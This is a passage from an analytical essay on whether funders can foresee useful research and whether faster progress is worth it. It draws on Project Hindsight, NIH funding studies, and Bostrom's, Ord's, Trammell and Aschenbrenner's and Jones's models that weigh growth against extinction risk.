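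These figures fit with the finding that nearly all the work was done to meet a defence need, because the need was usually general. It was clear that how deep a submarine can dive depends on the strength and weight of its hull material, and that more accurate missiles would need better gyroscopes. People could therefore fund work on metals and guidance years before they knew which submarine or missile would use it. They were much worse at predicting which components a particular weapon would lack. Even this limited foresight counts against the argument for breadth.

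It also depended on older science that nobody had done with weapons in mind. Sherwin said his results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over fifty years or more. Vannevar Bush, who ran American research during the Second World War, had already argued that practical work draws on a stock of basic knowledge.

### Medical research

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied the same method to medicine in 1976. They took the ten most important clinical advances of the previous thirty years in treating heart and lung disease. With consultants, they examined 4,000 scientific articles and judged 2,500 essential, according to Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010). Of the 529 key articles they then classified, 62% reported basic research, and 41% came from scientists who were not working on a clinical problem.

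Advocates of basic research usually quote the finding that 62% of the key articles were basic, but the share with no clinical aim, 41%, is a better test of foresight. The two figures imply that at least 21% of the articles were both basic and clinical, reporting research into how the body works that was done in order to treat a disease. Overall, 59% of the key articles had some clinical aim.

Even these figures may be unreliable. Times Higher Education reported in *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) that Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis and found the method ambiguous. The results depended heavily on the judgement of the people who picked the advances and the articles. When Grant's team followed citations back from advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, basic research made up at most about a fifth of the papers. Newborn care may be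 a more practical field than heart surgery, but a share that can drop from three-fifths to one-fifth when the method and field change is a weak basis for any budget.

A better test would start with research funding and trace where the results end up. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his co-authors did this in 2019 for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most of the country's academic medical research. They linked grants to the resulting papers, and those papers to the drug and biotechnology companies' patents that cited them.

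The NIH may give more to areas that are already promising and would have produced patents anyway, which makes the effect of the money hard to isolate. To get round this, the researchers used the fact that panels organised by scientific topic score the applications, but institutes organised mostly by disease hold the money. Two areas with equally good applications therefore sometimes received different amounts, more or less by luck. Comparing these areas showed that an extra $10 million led to between two and three extra patents. About half of those patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

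This is good evidence of spillovers. An official who judged a cancer grant only by its effect on cancer would miss about half its benefit, at least as measured by patents. However, the other half of the patents were for the intended disease. The NIH has more than twenty institutes and centres, so if the patents had been spread at random across diseases, far fewer would have been for the intended one. Officials' choice of disease therefore did affect which diseases benefited, even though they could not predict every use of the research.

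In a related 2025 study in *Science*, Azoulay, Matt Clancy and two colleagues asked what would have happened if the NIH had been 40% smaller, assuming it would have cut the grants its reviewers had ranked lowest. More than half of the drugs approved in the United States since 2000 had patents citing research by scientists on those grants. This is limited evidence that the reviewers could not tell which projects would matter. A company may cite a paper it could have done without, and very few of the drugs had patents that directly acknowledged one of the low-ranked grants. The patents on a drug also often cite many papers, so a cut as large as 40% would include research cited for many drugs even if the reviewers were fairly good judges. And the reviewers were scoring the quality of the science, not predicting which grants would lead to drugs.

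### Fields that wait for one another

A field can also stall because a neighbouring field hasn't caught up. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering gives the example of the transistor, which is much smaller than the vacuum tube it replaced. Engineers could not take full advantage of its size while the rest of the circuit consisted of bulky capacitors and coils. Some of them noticed this and supported work on tantalum capacitors and better coil materials, which let the whole circuit shrink.

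Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the tubes in a circuit take up 60 cubic centimetres and everything else takes up 40. Replacing the tubes with transistors that take up 1 cubic centimetre cuts the total from 100 to 41. Making the transistors ten times smaller would then cut it only to 40.1, while halving the size of the other components would cut it to 21.

Most complicated technologies depend on many separate advances. The Hindsight teams found about 100 to 150 new contributions in most of the systems they studied, and each one alone made little difference. In 2023, the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson found a similar pattern across whole industries. Productivity in American industries grew more slowly when some of their suppliers innovated quickly and others slowly. They think these imbalances explain a substantial part of why American productivity growth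 has slowed since the 1970s despite rapid progress in electronics.

This is a good argument against speeding up only one field. A government that paid only for faster vaccine design might still have to wait for factories and trials. Uniform acceleration avoids that mistake because it speeds up the slowest field too.

It does so expensively, though. If the capacitors are holding everyone back, much of the money spent on still smaller transistors is wasted for the time being. The people who dealt with the capacitors had no general theory of which research would be useful, but they were close enough to the circuits to see what was in the way. Similar work may have gone on elsewhere, but the Hindsight teams found no sign that anyone had used it, and they suspected that the researchers had been too far from the engineers who needed it. Bottlenecks are often easier to see than distant uses, but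 people can usually see them only at the time, not ten years ahead.

Research can be useful even when the project it was done for fails. The US Air Force never put its Navaho cruise missile into service, because ballistic missiles overtook it. But the Hindsight teams repeatedly traced the guidance systems, onboard computers and liquid-fuelled rocket engines of later missiles back to work done for Navaho.

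### How much foresight is enough

The evidence so far suggests that people can foresee, to a small extent, which research will be useful, and that they do this better for broad problems than for particular inventions. The question then is how much such limited foresight should affect which research a society funds.

Suppose that one of ten fields will hold the answer to the next great danger. Suppose also that progress in a field rises with the square root of the money spent on it, so that four times the money buys twice the progress. A funder who thinks all ten equally likely should split the budget equally. If she put everything into one field, she would make about three times as much progress there, but there would be a 90% chance that she had picked the wrong one.

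Now suppose she has some reason to favour one field and thinks the other nine are equally likely to matter. To maximise expected progress in whichever field turns out to matter, she should give each field a share of the budget proportional to the square of its probability of mattering.

| Chance that the favoured field holds the answer | Best share of the budget for that field | Gain in expected progress over an equal split |
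|---|---|---|
| 10% (no foresight) | 10% | none |
| 20% | 36% | 5% |
| 30% | 62% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 67% |

The numbers depend on the square root, which is only a convenient assumption, and the table ignores spillovers between fields, which would favour a more equal split. The table also assumes the funder is right about her own foresight. If she believes the chance is 50% and it is really 10%, she will do much worse than someone who splits the money equally. Still, the table shows why both sides have a point. Weak foresight justifies moving a good deal of money away from an equal split, but doing so gains very little, so a funder who suspects she is overconfident may reasonably keep the equal split. With stronger foresight, an equal split is quite wasteful.

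A funder who can't predict which field will matter has a reason to support many fields, but not a reason to spend more or less. This holds whether she has $1 billion or $100 billion, and whether she wants science to go faster or slower. Accelerating every field needs a further reason, such as the high average return on research that Jones and Summers estimated. People often confuse supporting many fields with accelerating them all, because most of those who favour variety in research also favour more research.

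Governments have supported a variety of research without trying to accelerate every field. After the Second World War, the US government funded science mainly for defence and health, and an essay from the Belfer Center describes how it left scientists fairly free to follow their own priorities within those purposes. Officials picked the problems and mostly left the methods to the researchers, which fits what Hindsight suggests people can and can't foresee.

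Having a variety of funders also helps. The Hindsight teams found that a significant number of important scientific contributions came from people who were not recognised experts. Typically, a researcher had disagreed with colleagues about whether an approach was worth pursuing, left, and found money elsewhere. If there had been only one funder, even one with good judgement, it would probably have backed the colleagues.

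### Unforeseen harms

The largest gap in the argument for breadth is that research has unforeseen harms as well as unforeseen benefits. Both arise when someone finds a new use for what someone else learned for a different reason. If about half the patents from a medical grant are for a disease the funder didn't have in mind, some of the research's other consequences will also be unforeseen, and a few of those may be weapons.

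Every useful event that Project Hindsight's teams counted was a contribution to a weapon or other military equipment. The report defends fundamental research by pointing out that nobody looking for a new source of power would have found the atomic nucleus without the work of people like Curie and Fermi. Marie Curie began studying radioactivity in the 1890s, decades before anyone knew that a nucleus could split. Two of the systems in the study are nuclear warheads. Whether those warheads kept the peace or put everyone in danger, Curie could not have foreseen them, and a funder who had backed her for the good of medicine would have helped to make them possible.

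If nobody can predict how research will turn out, speeding up every field brings forward unknown dangers as well as unknown remedies. The argument for accelerating all research must therefore also assume that the remedies will, on the whole, be enough to deal with the dangers. Deutsch believes something like this. He argues that the harm from an innovation is always limited as long as people can go on learning, while the good can continue without limit. He may be right, but he leaves out the case that worries his critics most, in which people can no longer learn, for example because they are dead.

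Wildavsky's argument has the same limit, and his exception for large-scale harm suggests that he saw it. But to apply that exception, someone has to predict which experiments could cause harm on that scale. A society that relies on resilience for nearly everything must still try to anticipate the few errors it could not survive.

The dangers of research may be easier to predict than its benefits. A scientist studying an obscure bacterium doesn't know whether the work will ever lead to a cure, but one who sets out to make a deadly virus spread more easily through the air knows what the virus could do if it escaped, even if the experiment also teaches something about vaccines. Most cases are less clear, and it is often very hard to separate protective work from dangerous work. But when people can already see the danger in a particular project, not knowing which other research will prove useful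 isn't a reason to speed that project up.

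## What speed is worth if humanity's time is finite

Faster research makes dangers arrive sooner, and one of them might end humanity. Estimates of the benefits of progress usually omit this possibility, although it could change how much speed is worth.

Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* by calculating how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and he supposed that 10 billion people could live around an average one. Because the stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, on these figures every second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives, and far more if minds could run on computers.

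Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, even though they seem to make speeding it up better than almost anything else a person could do. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, getting everything a year sooner would justify raising the chance of extinction by only about one in a billion.

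The conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which we have obligations mainly to people who are alive or will be born. On this view extinction is terrible because it cuts existing lives short, by an average of perhaps 40 years each, and he thought this made it comparable to world poverty or disease. But someone who holds this view and thinks advanced technology might stop ageing has a strong reason to hurry, because people alive now can benefit only if they survive until it arrives.

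About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If a technology would let everyone still alive go on living for a very long time, those 60 million people would lose as much from a year's delay as from extinction. Someone who counted only people alive today could therefore accept up to roughly 0.75 percentage points of extra extinction risk to avoid the delay. That is several million times what Bostrom's calculation allows someone who counts all possible people.

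### What an advancement gains and loses

In Bostrom's calculation, speed is still good but much less important than safety. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord asks a more basic question: whether advancing all progress by a year is good at all. He says the answer depends on what eventually ends humanity, which people who write about the value of progress rarely discuss.

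Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, derives the result. Let v(t) be the value of year t, counting everything good and bad that happens in it. Year 0 is the present and T is humanity's last year. Without any change, the future is worth

v(0) + v(1) + … + v(T)

An advancement of one year takes society straight to the conditions of year 1, and every later stage also comes a year early. If the end is exogenous, it stays on the same calendar date. Humanity then has one more year at the end, in conditions it would never otherwise have reached, and the future is worth

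v(1) + v(2) + … + v(T) + v(T+1)

The change is v(T+1) − v(0). Neighbouring years usually differ little in value, so this is roughly v(T) − v(0). Humanity gains another year like its last one and loses a year like the present one.

If the end is endogenous, it also comes a year early, so there is no extra year at the end and the change is −v(0).

In a made-up world that lasts five years, with values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the totals are:

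| | Value of each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No advancement | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 150 |
| Advancement, exogenous end | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 200 |
| Advancement, endogenous end | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 140 |

If the end is endogenous, life is better in each of the first four years, but the total is lower. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

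The middle years cancel out, so the result doesn't depend on what the curve does between now and the end, or directly on how long humanity lasts. It does depend on the present year being good. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, mentions that technology's record may be extremely bad if animals count, because of factory farming. If the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good about the present, skipping a year is a gain, and under Ord's formula speeding up is good even with an endogenous end.

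The derivation also assumes that people can add up value across years. Someone might care instead about the average value of the years humanity lives through. In the example, the advancement with an endogenous end raises that average from 30 to 35. But anyone who judges by the average would also have to prefer a humanity that existed only for its best year, with an average of 50, and few people would accept that.

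Ord's examples of exogenous ends include the sun burning out, an asteroid impact and a supervolcanic eruption. Nuclear war, running out of resources too early and a slow decline under accumulated bureaucracy or decadence are endogenous. In Bostrom's calculation of what is lost through delay, the timing is exogenous, because the stars burn down on the same schedule however fast people reach them.

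An advancement happens once, but some policies might make progress permanently faster, which Ord calls a speed-up. If progress were permanently 1% faster, a society that would have lasted 10,000 years before destroying itself would pass through the same stages in about 9,900. It would lose 1% of the value of its whole future, which is far worse than losing one year. If the end were exogenous, the society would instead spend about 99 more years at or beyond the level it would otherwise have ended at. Ord suspects that permanent speed-ups are rare, because someone else would probably have made the same improvement later. For example, people invented farming independently in at least five places, so the first farmers probably advanced progress without permanently speeding it up.

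### When nobody knows which end is coming

Nobody knows how humanity will end, so a policy has to allow for both possibilities. As an illustration, let p be the probability that the end is endogenous, and suppose that the value of each year is otherwise the same in both cases. The expected change from a one-year advancement is

(1 − p) × [v(T) − v(0)] − p × v(0) = (1 − p) × v(T) − v(0)

If progress is advanced by a year, humanity loses the present year, worth v(0), whatever causes its end. It gains a final year, worth v(T), only if the end is exogenous, meaning that its date doesn't depend on the pace of progress. If p is the probability that the end is not exogenous, the advancement is good when p is below 1 − v(0)/v(T).

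| Value of the final year, as a multiple of today's | Advancement is good if the chance of an endogenous end is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | never good |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

Ord thinks the case for progress might be rescued if humanity's end is exogenous, meaning that its date doesn't depend on how fast we advance, and he calls this approach potentially promising. If the final years are ten times as good as today's, a chance of just over 10% that the end is exogenous is enough to make the case. But a civilisation that lasted until its sun burned out might spend its last years in poverty and decline, and an advancement would then add one more year like those.

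The value of the final year may also depend on how humanity ends. Only its value under an exogenous end matters, because with an endogenous end the loss is v(0) however high the curve had risen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity destroys itself when life is 100 times as good as now, and a 20% chance that it lasts until some external end, by which time life is half as good as now. The expected change from the advancement is 0.2 × 0.5 − 1, a loss of 0.9 of a present year, even though the average final year is about 80 times as good as today's. If the final year were worth 3 with an endogenous end and 50 with an exogenous one, the expected change would be 0.2 × 50 − 1, a gain of 9 present years.

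*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that worlds with exogenous ends probably contain more value than worlds where civilisation destroys itself. A civilisation that destroys itself has probably not spread far into space, since scattered settlements are hard to destroy together. It has probably also governed itself badly and ended early. Someone who thinks both kinds of world are equally likely should therefore favour progress.

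Part of this argument relies on the wrong quantity, a world's total value. A world that lasts a billion years at today's standard of living contains a vast amount of value, but an advancement gains nothing there, because the extra year at the end is no better than the one lost now. Spreading through space helps the argument only if it makes the final year better or gives it more people. The reply also gives a counter-example where endogenous ends are 15 times as likely as exogenous ones and exogenous worlds are 10 times as valuable, so slowing down is better. In Ord's model, with those odds, an advancement is good only if the final year of an exogenous world is worth more than 16 present years.

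A more serious objection in the same reply is that hurried work tends to be careless, so speeding up may itself make an endogenous end more likely. In that case p is not fixed, and the policy might destroy a future humanity would otherwise have had. Bostrom's comparison then applies, and a very small increase in risk could outweigh everything the advancement gained.

### Discounting the future

Economists usually give later benefits less weight, and a supporter of acceleration could answer Ord by doing the same. At the 5% discount rate that Jones and Summers used, more than 99% of the value of a permanent gain comes in the first hundred years. Their estimate would therefore hardly change if the gains stopped after a century, and it leaves out whatever would be lost if humanity ended sooner.

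Ord accepts some reasons for discounting. It makes sense to discount the income of richer descendants, but this doesn't apply to v(t), which measures how good people's lives are, not their income. People should also allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy a benefit, but they can do this by estimating when humanity might end. Ord rejects what remains, "pure time preference", which means valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later. He cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits went to others, such as their children or future generations.

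Suppose value grows by 1% a year and humanity's own technology will end humanity in a hundred years. Without discounting, a one-year advancement adds improvements worth 1.7 present years but loses a final year worth 2.7, for a net loss of one present year. At a 2% discount rate, the improvements are worth 0.64 present years and the lost final year 0.37. Changing only the discount rate therefore turns the net loss into a gain of about 0.27.

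Ord finds this a troubling reason to favour progress, since it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Cowen can't make this reply, because his case for growth depends on counting future happiness as much as present happiness.

Jason Crawford of the progress movement favours progress for a different reason. In his exchange with Clara Collier, published a month before Ord's essay, he says that he isn't a utilitarian. He wants to live in a world of progress and wants the same for everyone he cares about. His view doesn't depend on adding up value over all of humanity's future, so Ord's sum is a much weaker objection to it. But a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people he cares about, so he still has to ask whether faster progress makes one more likely.

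According to Collier and Crawford, people in the progress movement also commonly object to arguments about the far future by saying that nobody can predict it or influence it in a controlled way. Collier agrees that she can't say what the world will be like in a million years, but she replies that technologies of the next few decades could still have an outsized effect on civilisation, and that people can study those technologies.

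Ord's argument works only if a year's lead lasts until the end of humanity, which may be a very long time away. If the lead fades earlier, the gain is the value of a year at that time minus the value of a year now. For example, if it fades after 200 years, when life is five times as good as now, the advancement is worth four present years, however humanity eventually ends. This is a good answer for anyone who thinks the effects of present policies disappear within a few centuries, but it fails if the catastrophe comes before the lead has faded. If people would otherwise take thirty years to invent a weapon that kills everyone, a society that is still a year ahead will invent it in twenty-nine.

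### Natural extinction and time at risk

Progress might also lengthen humanity's future by protecting it from natural threats. A society with good enough telescopes and rockets could deflect an asteroid that would have wiped out an earlier society. Ord likes the idea but doubts that this protection helps much, because natural extinction is unlikely and progress seems to be creating larger risks. A typical species lasts about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of roughly one in a million per year. Achieving complete protection a year sooner would therefore remove roughly a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

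Even such a small reduction might be worth a lot. If the future is worth as much as a billion present years, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 1,000 present years, far more than the one year that an advancement skips. But an advancement that also added two in a million to the chance of self-destruction would do more harm than good. With stakes this large, the skipped year hardly matters compared with whether faster progress removes more risk than it adds.

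An advancement might also remove some of the man-made risk. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, which builds up for as long as people live with them. If an advancement shortens that period by a year, humanity may avoid a year of the danger. Ord accepts that an advancement that skips risk could be good even when humanity's end is endogenous. If the next year carries a 0.1% chance of extinction and the future after it is worth 10,000 present years, skipping the year and its risk gains the value of about 9 present years.

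A transition risk is different, because people incur it once, by passing through a change. An experiment with a 1% chance of destroying the world is as dangerous this year as next, so doing it sooner does not reduce the risk. An extra year might also give people time to find out that the experiment is dangerous.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that speeding up every sector may lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because society spends less time at each level of technology. Someone on a progress forum asked for a good response to Ord, and the only reply recommended this work. It is a better response than pointing to the historical benefits of progress, because those all come from societies that survived.

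### Progress and stagnation

Crawford thinks progress is fragile. For most of human history, inventive periods were short, and the Industrial Revolution was the first to keep accelerating. He sees signs of a slowdown over the past fifty years or so, and thinks public hostility to technology is one of the main causes. If he is right, the world's choice may be between progress and stagnation, rather than between the same progress a year sooner or a year later.

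Ord agrees that progress may well be better than stasis, even if humanity eventually destroys itself and progress makes it do so sooner. Suppose progress gives humanity 1,000 more years that are on average ten times as good as today, while stagnation gives it 5,000 years like the present. Progress then yields twice as much value. This is a reason to prevent stagnation, but someone who accepts it could still think progress is already fast enough.

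Some supporters go further and expect institutions to decay without enough growth, which would leave people more exposed to natural disasters and wars. Ord considers a version of this argument in which the world is most stable when the economy grows by 3–5% a year. On that assumption, raising growth from 2% would be good, but raising it above 5% might be bad. A government that wants stability would therefore aim for a rate in that range, and a policy of going as fast as possible would need further justification.

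### What the argument leaves standing

Ord's argument leaves open that advancing some kinds of progress relative to others can change how good the future is and how long it lasts. He regards this as different from what advocates of progress usually propose, because it supports only certain parts of progress. Suppose that advancing everything by a year does one unit of harm, and that advancing the protective fields alone would do four units of good. If the effects simply add up, advancing all the other fields does five units of harm. A society that can separate them should then want to hold the other fields back, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for advocates of progress.

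In the Forethought essay, Ord thinks it may be best to favour moral and institutional progress, and that there may even be a case for delaying scientific, technological and economic progress, which made nuclear weapons and large-scale climate change possible. These categories are very broad, since technology also includes vaccines and sensors that detect new viruses. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* lists better forecasting and work against pandemics among the advances that could reduce risk, and favours speeding up whatever has no clear connection with catastrophe. It also warns that such connections can be hard to foresee, as they were in early nuclear physics.

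In practice, any attempt to speed up progress also changes which fields move first, and this side effect could easily matter more than the speed. Ord estimates that advancing progress by a year might take something like the combined effort of everyone alive for a year. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years, most of them at a high and steady level, and its end would come at the same time however fast it progressed. The year's advancement would then be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term dangers. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

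## Economic models that weigh growth against catastrophe

If survival matters far more than a year gained or lost, as Bostrom's and Ord's calculations suggest, the main question is whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Economists have studied this with models in which technology raises incomes and may also kill everyone. The results of three of these models differ widely, mainly because their assumptions differ about the kind of danger technology brings and whether safety improves along with it.

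### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the distinction between state risk and transition risk, and much of what these models show depends on it. As an example of state risk, suppose a society has nuclear weapons, no reliable way to prevent nuclear war, and a 0.2% chance of destroying itself each year. If it takes 100 years to find a reliable way to prevent war, its chance of surviving until then is about 82%. If it goes through the same stages of development twice as fast, it is in danger for only 50 years and its chance of surviving is about 90%.

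Now suppose the society also runs ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of destroying the world. Its chance of surviving all ten is about 90%, whether it runs them over ten years or a hundred. It can reduce this risk only by skipping some of the experiments.

Many real dangers involve both kinds of risk. A laboratory that makes a deadly virus could let it escape during the work, which is a transition risk. Once the laboratory publishes its methods, other people can repeat the work, which is a state risk that lasts until there is a good defence.

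### When growth pays for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone. In their simplest model the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, and a society passes through every level of technology once. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels:

probability of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

Suppose a society will spend 50 years at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, 50 years at 0.3% and 50 more at 0.1%, after which it will be safe. Its cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.25, and its chance of surviving is 78%. At double speed, each period lasts half as long, so the cumulative risk is 0.125 and the chance of surviving is 88%. People living through the acceleration would see the hazard rate triple after 25 years instead of 50, and they might well conclude, correctly in the short run, that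 speed was making the world more dangerous.

If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, however fast technology advances. Faster progress then can't make a catastrophe more likely, though it may bring it forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in their slides that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual view that people who care about the distant future are the ones who should want to slow down.

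Stopping altogether is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard rate then stays at its current level permanently. At 0.1% a year, a society has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. Going back to an earlier, safer time wouldn't help for long either, because a world reset to 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

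All this assumes that the hazard rate will eventually fall. To explain why it might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption for safety, either by banning risky products or by paying for things like pandemic detection. Let A be the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume, and let x be the fraction of this that they do consume. The hazard rate is

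hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how much giving up consumption reduces the danger. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people go on consuming the same fraction of output, the hazard rate doubles. But if they keep their old standard of living and put everything they gain into safety, the fraction they consume, x, falls by half, and so does the hazard rate (2 × ¼). Growth can therefore make the society safer only because the model assumes that β is larger than α. If β were no larger than α, no amount of growth would prevent an eventual catastrophe.

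The government chooses x to make people as well off as possible, giving less weight to later years. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the government spends nothing on safety, so the hazard rate rises. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds little to their well-being and they have more to lose, so the government spends more and more on safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after similar curves for pollution.

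Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has an upper limit. The society has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people continue to value extra consumption so much that the government never makes them safe enough.

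The simulation begins in 1949 and uses a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 2% and technology growth of 2% a year. In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at roughly 0.18% in about 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

The growth has to continue. With these parameters, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time, or a catastrophe becomes certain.

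The same society regulates heavily. In the long run, people in the simulation could increase their consumption by 2% a year, but they increase it by only about 0.8% because the rest goes to safety. After a century, they are giving up more than two-thirds of what they could consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, and that anyone who reads Andreessen's manifesto as opposing such sacrifices will need other reasons to agree with him.

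In this model, a sudden ten-year advance in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65% to nearly 66%, so a one-year advance would raise it by about 0.07 points. Cutting the hazard rate by a tenth for the next ten years, and changing nothing else, would help about as much as the one-year advance. If that advance takes anything like the effort Ord estimated, the cut in the hazard rate seems likely to take far less effort. So even in a model where acceleration makes people safer, it may be an inefficient way to improve safety.

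### When speed raises the risk

The result depends on safety keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counter-example in which policies and tools make the world safer at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. The hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x represents those policies and tools. x shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is years from now. If A grows with the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If A grows with the 1.5th power instead, cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero. Treaties and inspection might be examples of x.

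Transition risk also changes the result, depending on how much acceleration raises the danger per year. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the danger per year, total risk stays the same because the danger lasts half as long. Total risk rises if the danger per year more than doubles and falls if it less than doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good government can often make acceleration safe even when the danger more than doubles, because it responds with more safety measures. This works only once the government has begun to spend on safety, and only for measures that protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses costs the same whether one laboratory or twenty are working on viruses, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates the saving from shared measures.

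In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A society growing more slowly than that can become both richer and safer by speeding up. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, the safest rate may be finite if the yearly danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

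2PM concludes that slowing down usually increases the chance of disaster when danger already exists. But even if the safest speed is above zero, it may be lower than today's. Suppose a stretch of technological development takes 100 years at today's speed and the state risk is 0.02% a year. Suppose also that the yearly transition risk rises with the square of the speed. In one world the transition risk at today's speed is 0.005% a year, and in another it is 0.08%.

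| Speed | Chance of catastrophe, small transition risk | Chance of catastrophe, large transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Today's | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| Twice today's | 2.0% | 15.6% |
| Four times today's | 2.5% | 27.7% |

The safest speed is twice today's in the first world and half of today's in the second. Stopping is a mistake in both, because both have some state risk. A government can't know whether to speed up or slow down without knowing how the two kinds of risk compare, and nobody has measured that.

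### How much risk prosperity is worth

A society might also accept some risk of extinction in return for a much better life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones (not the Jones who estimated the returns to research with Summers) asks how much risk it might accept. His example is artificial intelligence that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but the calculation would apply to any technology that offers fast growth at some risk of killing everyone.

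A society uses the technology for T years and then stops. Consumption grows at a rate g while the technology is in use, and each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. Jones first assumes log utility, which is the case where γ is 1. If today's consumption counts as 1, well-being after T years is ū + gT, where ū is the value of a year of life today. The society wants to maximise

e^(−δT) × (ū + gT)

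Another year of use adds g to well-being and puts everything the society already has at risk, which costs δ × (ū + gT). The best time to stop is when the two are equal:

T = 1/δ − ū/g

To estimate ū, Jones uses the amount Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so ū is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best T is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and there is a 33% chance that everyone dies. If the yearly risk is 2%, T is 50 − 60, which is below zero, so the society should stop at once. The same is true for any yearly risk above g/ū, or about 1.7%. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The best T depends heavily on the yearly risk, and nobody knows what it is.

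If the society survives, its consumption rises 55-fold over forty years, but its expected well-being rises much less. Well-being is 6 today and would be 10 after forty years, with a 67% chance of surviving that long, so the expected value is 6.7. The society therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for an expected improvement of 12% in well-being.

Few technologies offer 10% growth. If the technology gave 2%, about as fast as American incomes have grown over the past 150 years, the dividing line would fall to 0.33% a year.

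The answer changes sharply when γ is higher. The table shows Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1%.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is 6 today and can never reach 7. Even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth, which doesn't justify much risk. Allowing for the growth people would get anyway, Jones finds that a society with this γ should refuse infinite consumption if the one-time risk of extinction is above about 7%. With a γ of 3, the limit is 2.6%.

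Rich and poor people would also disagree about when to stop. With log utility and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American should want to stop at once, but someone who consumes a quarter as much should want about four more years. A single world policy would therefore impose a risk on some people for the sake of growth that matters more to others.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. Jones supposes that the technology would halve the death rate from ordinary causes, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With a γ of 2 and 10% growth, the largest one-time risk worth taking rises from 4.9% to 29%. He discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the death rate, so if well-being stays constant, the future is worth 50 years of present life at the old death rate (1 ÷ 0.02) and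 about 67 years at the new one (1 ÷ 0.015). A person who wants to maximise expected well-being would accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything to go from 50 to 67, which accounts for most of the 29%.

This part of the argument assumes that people can get the longer lives only by taking the risk. If ordinary medical research would extend lives as much fifty years later, taking the risk would save only the people who would otherwise die in those fifty years.

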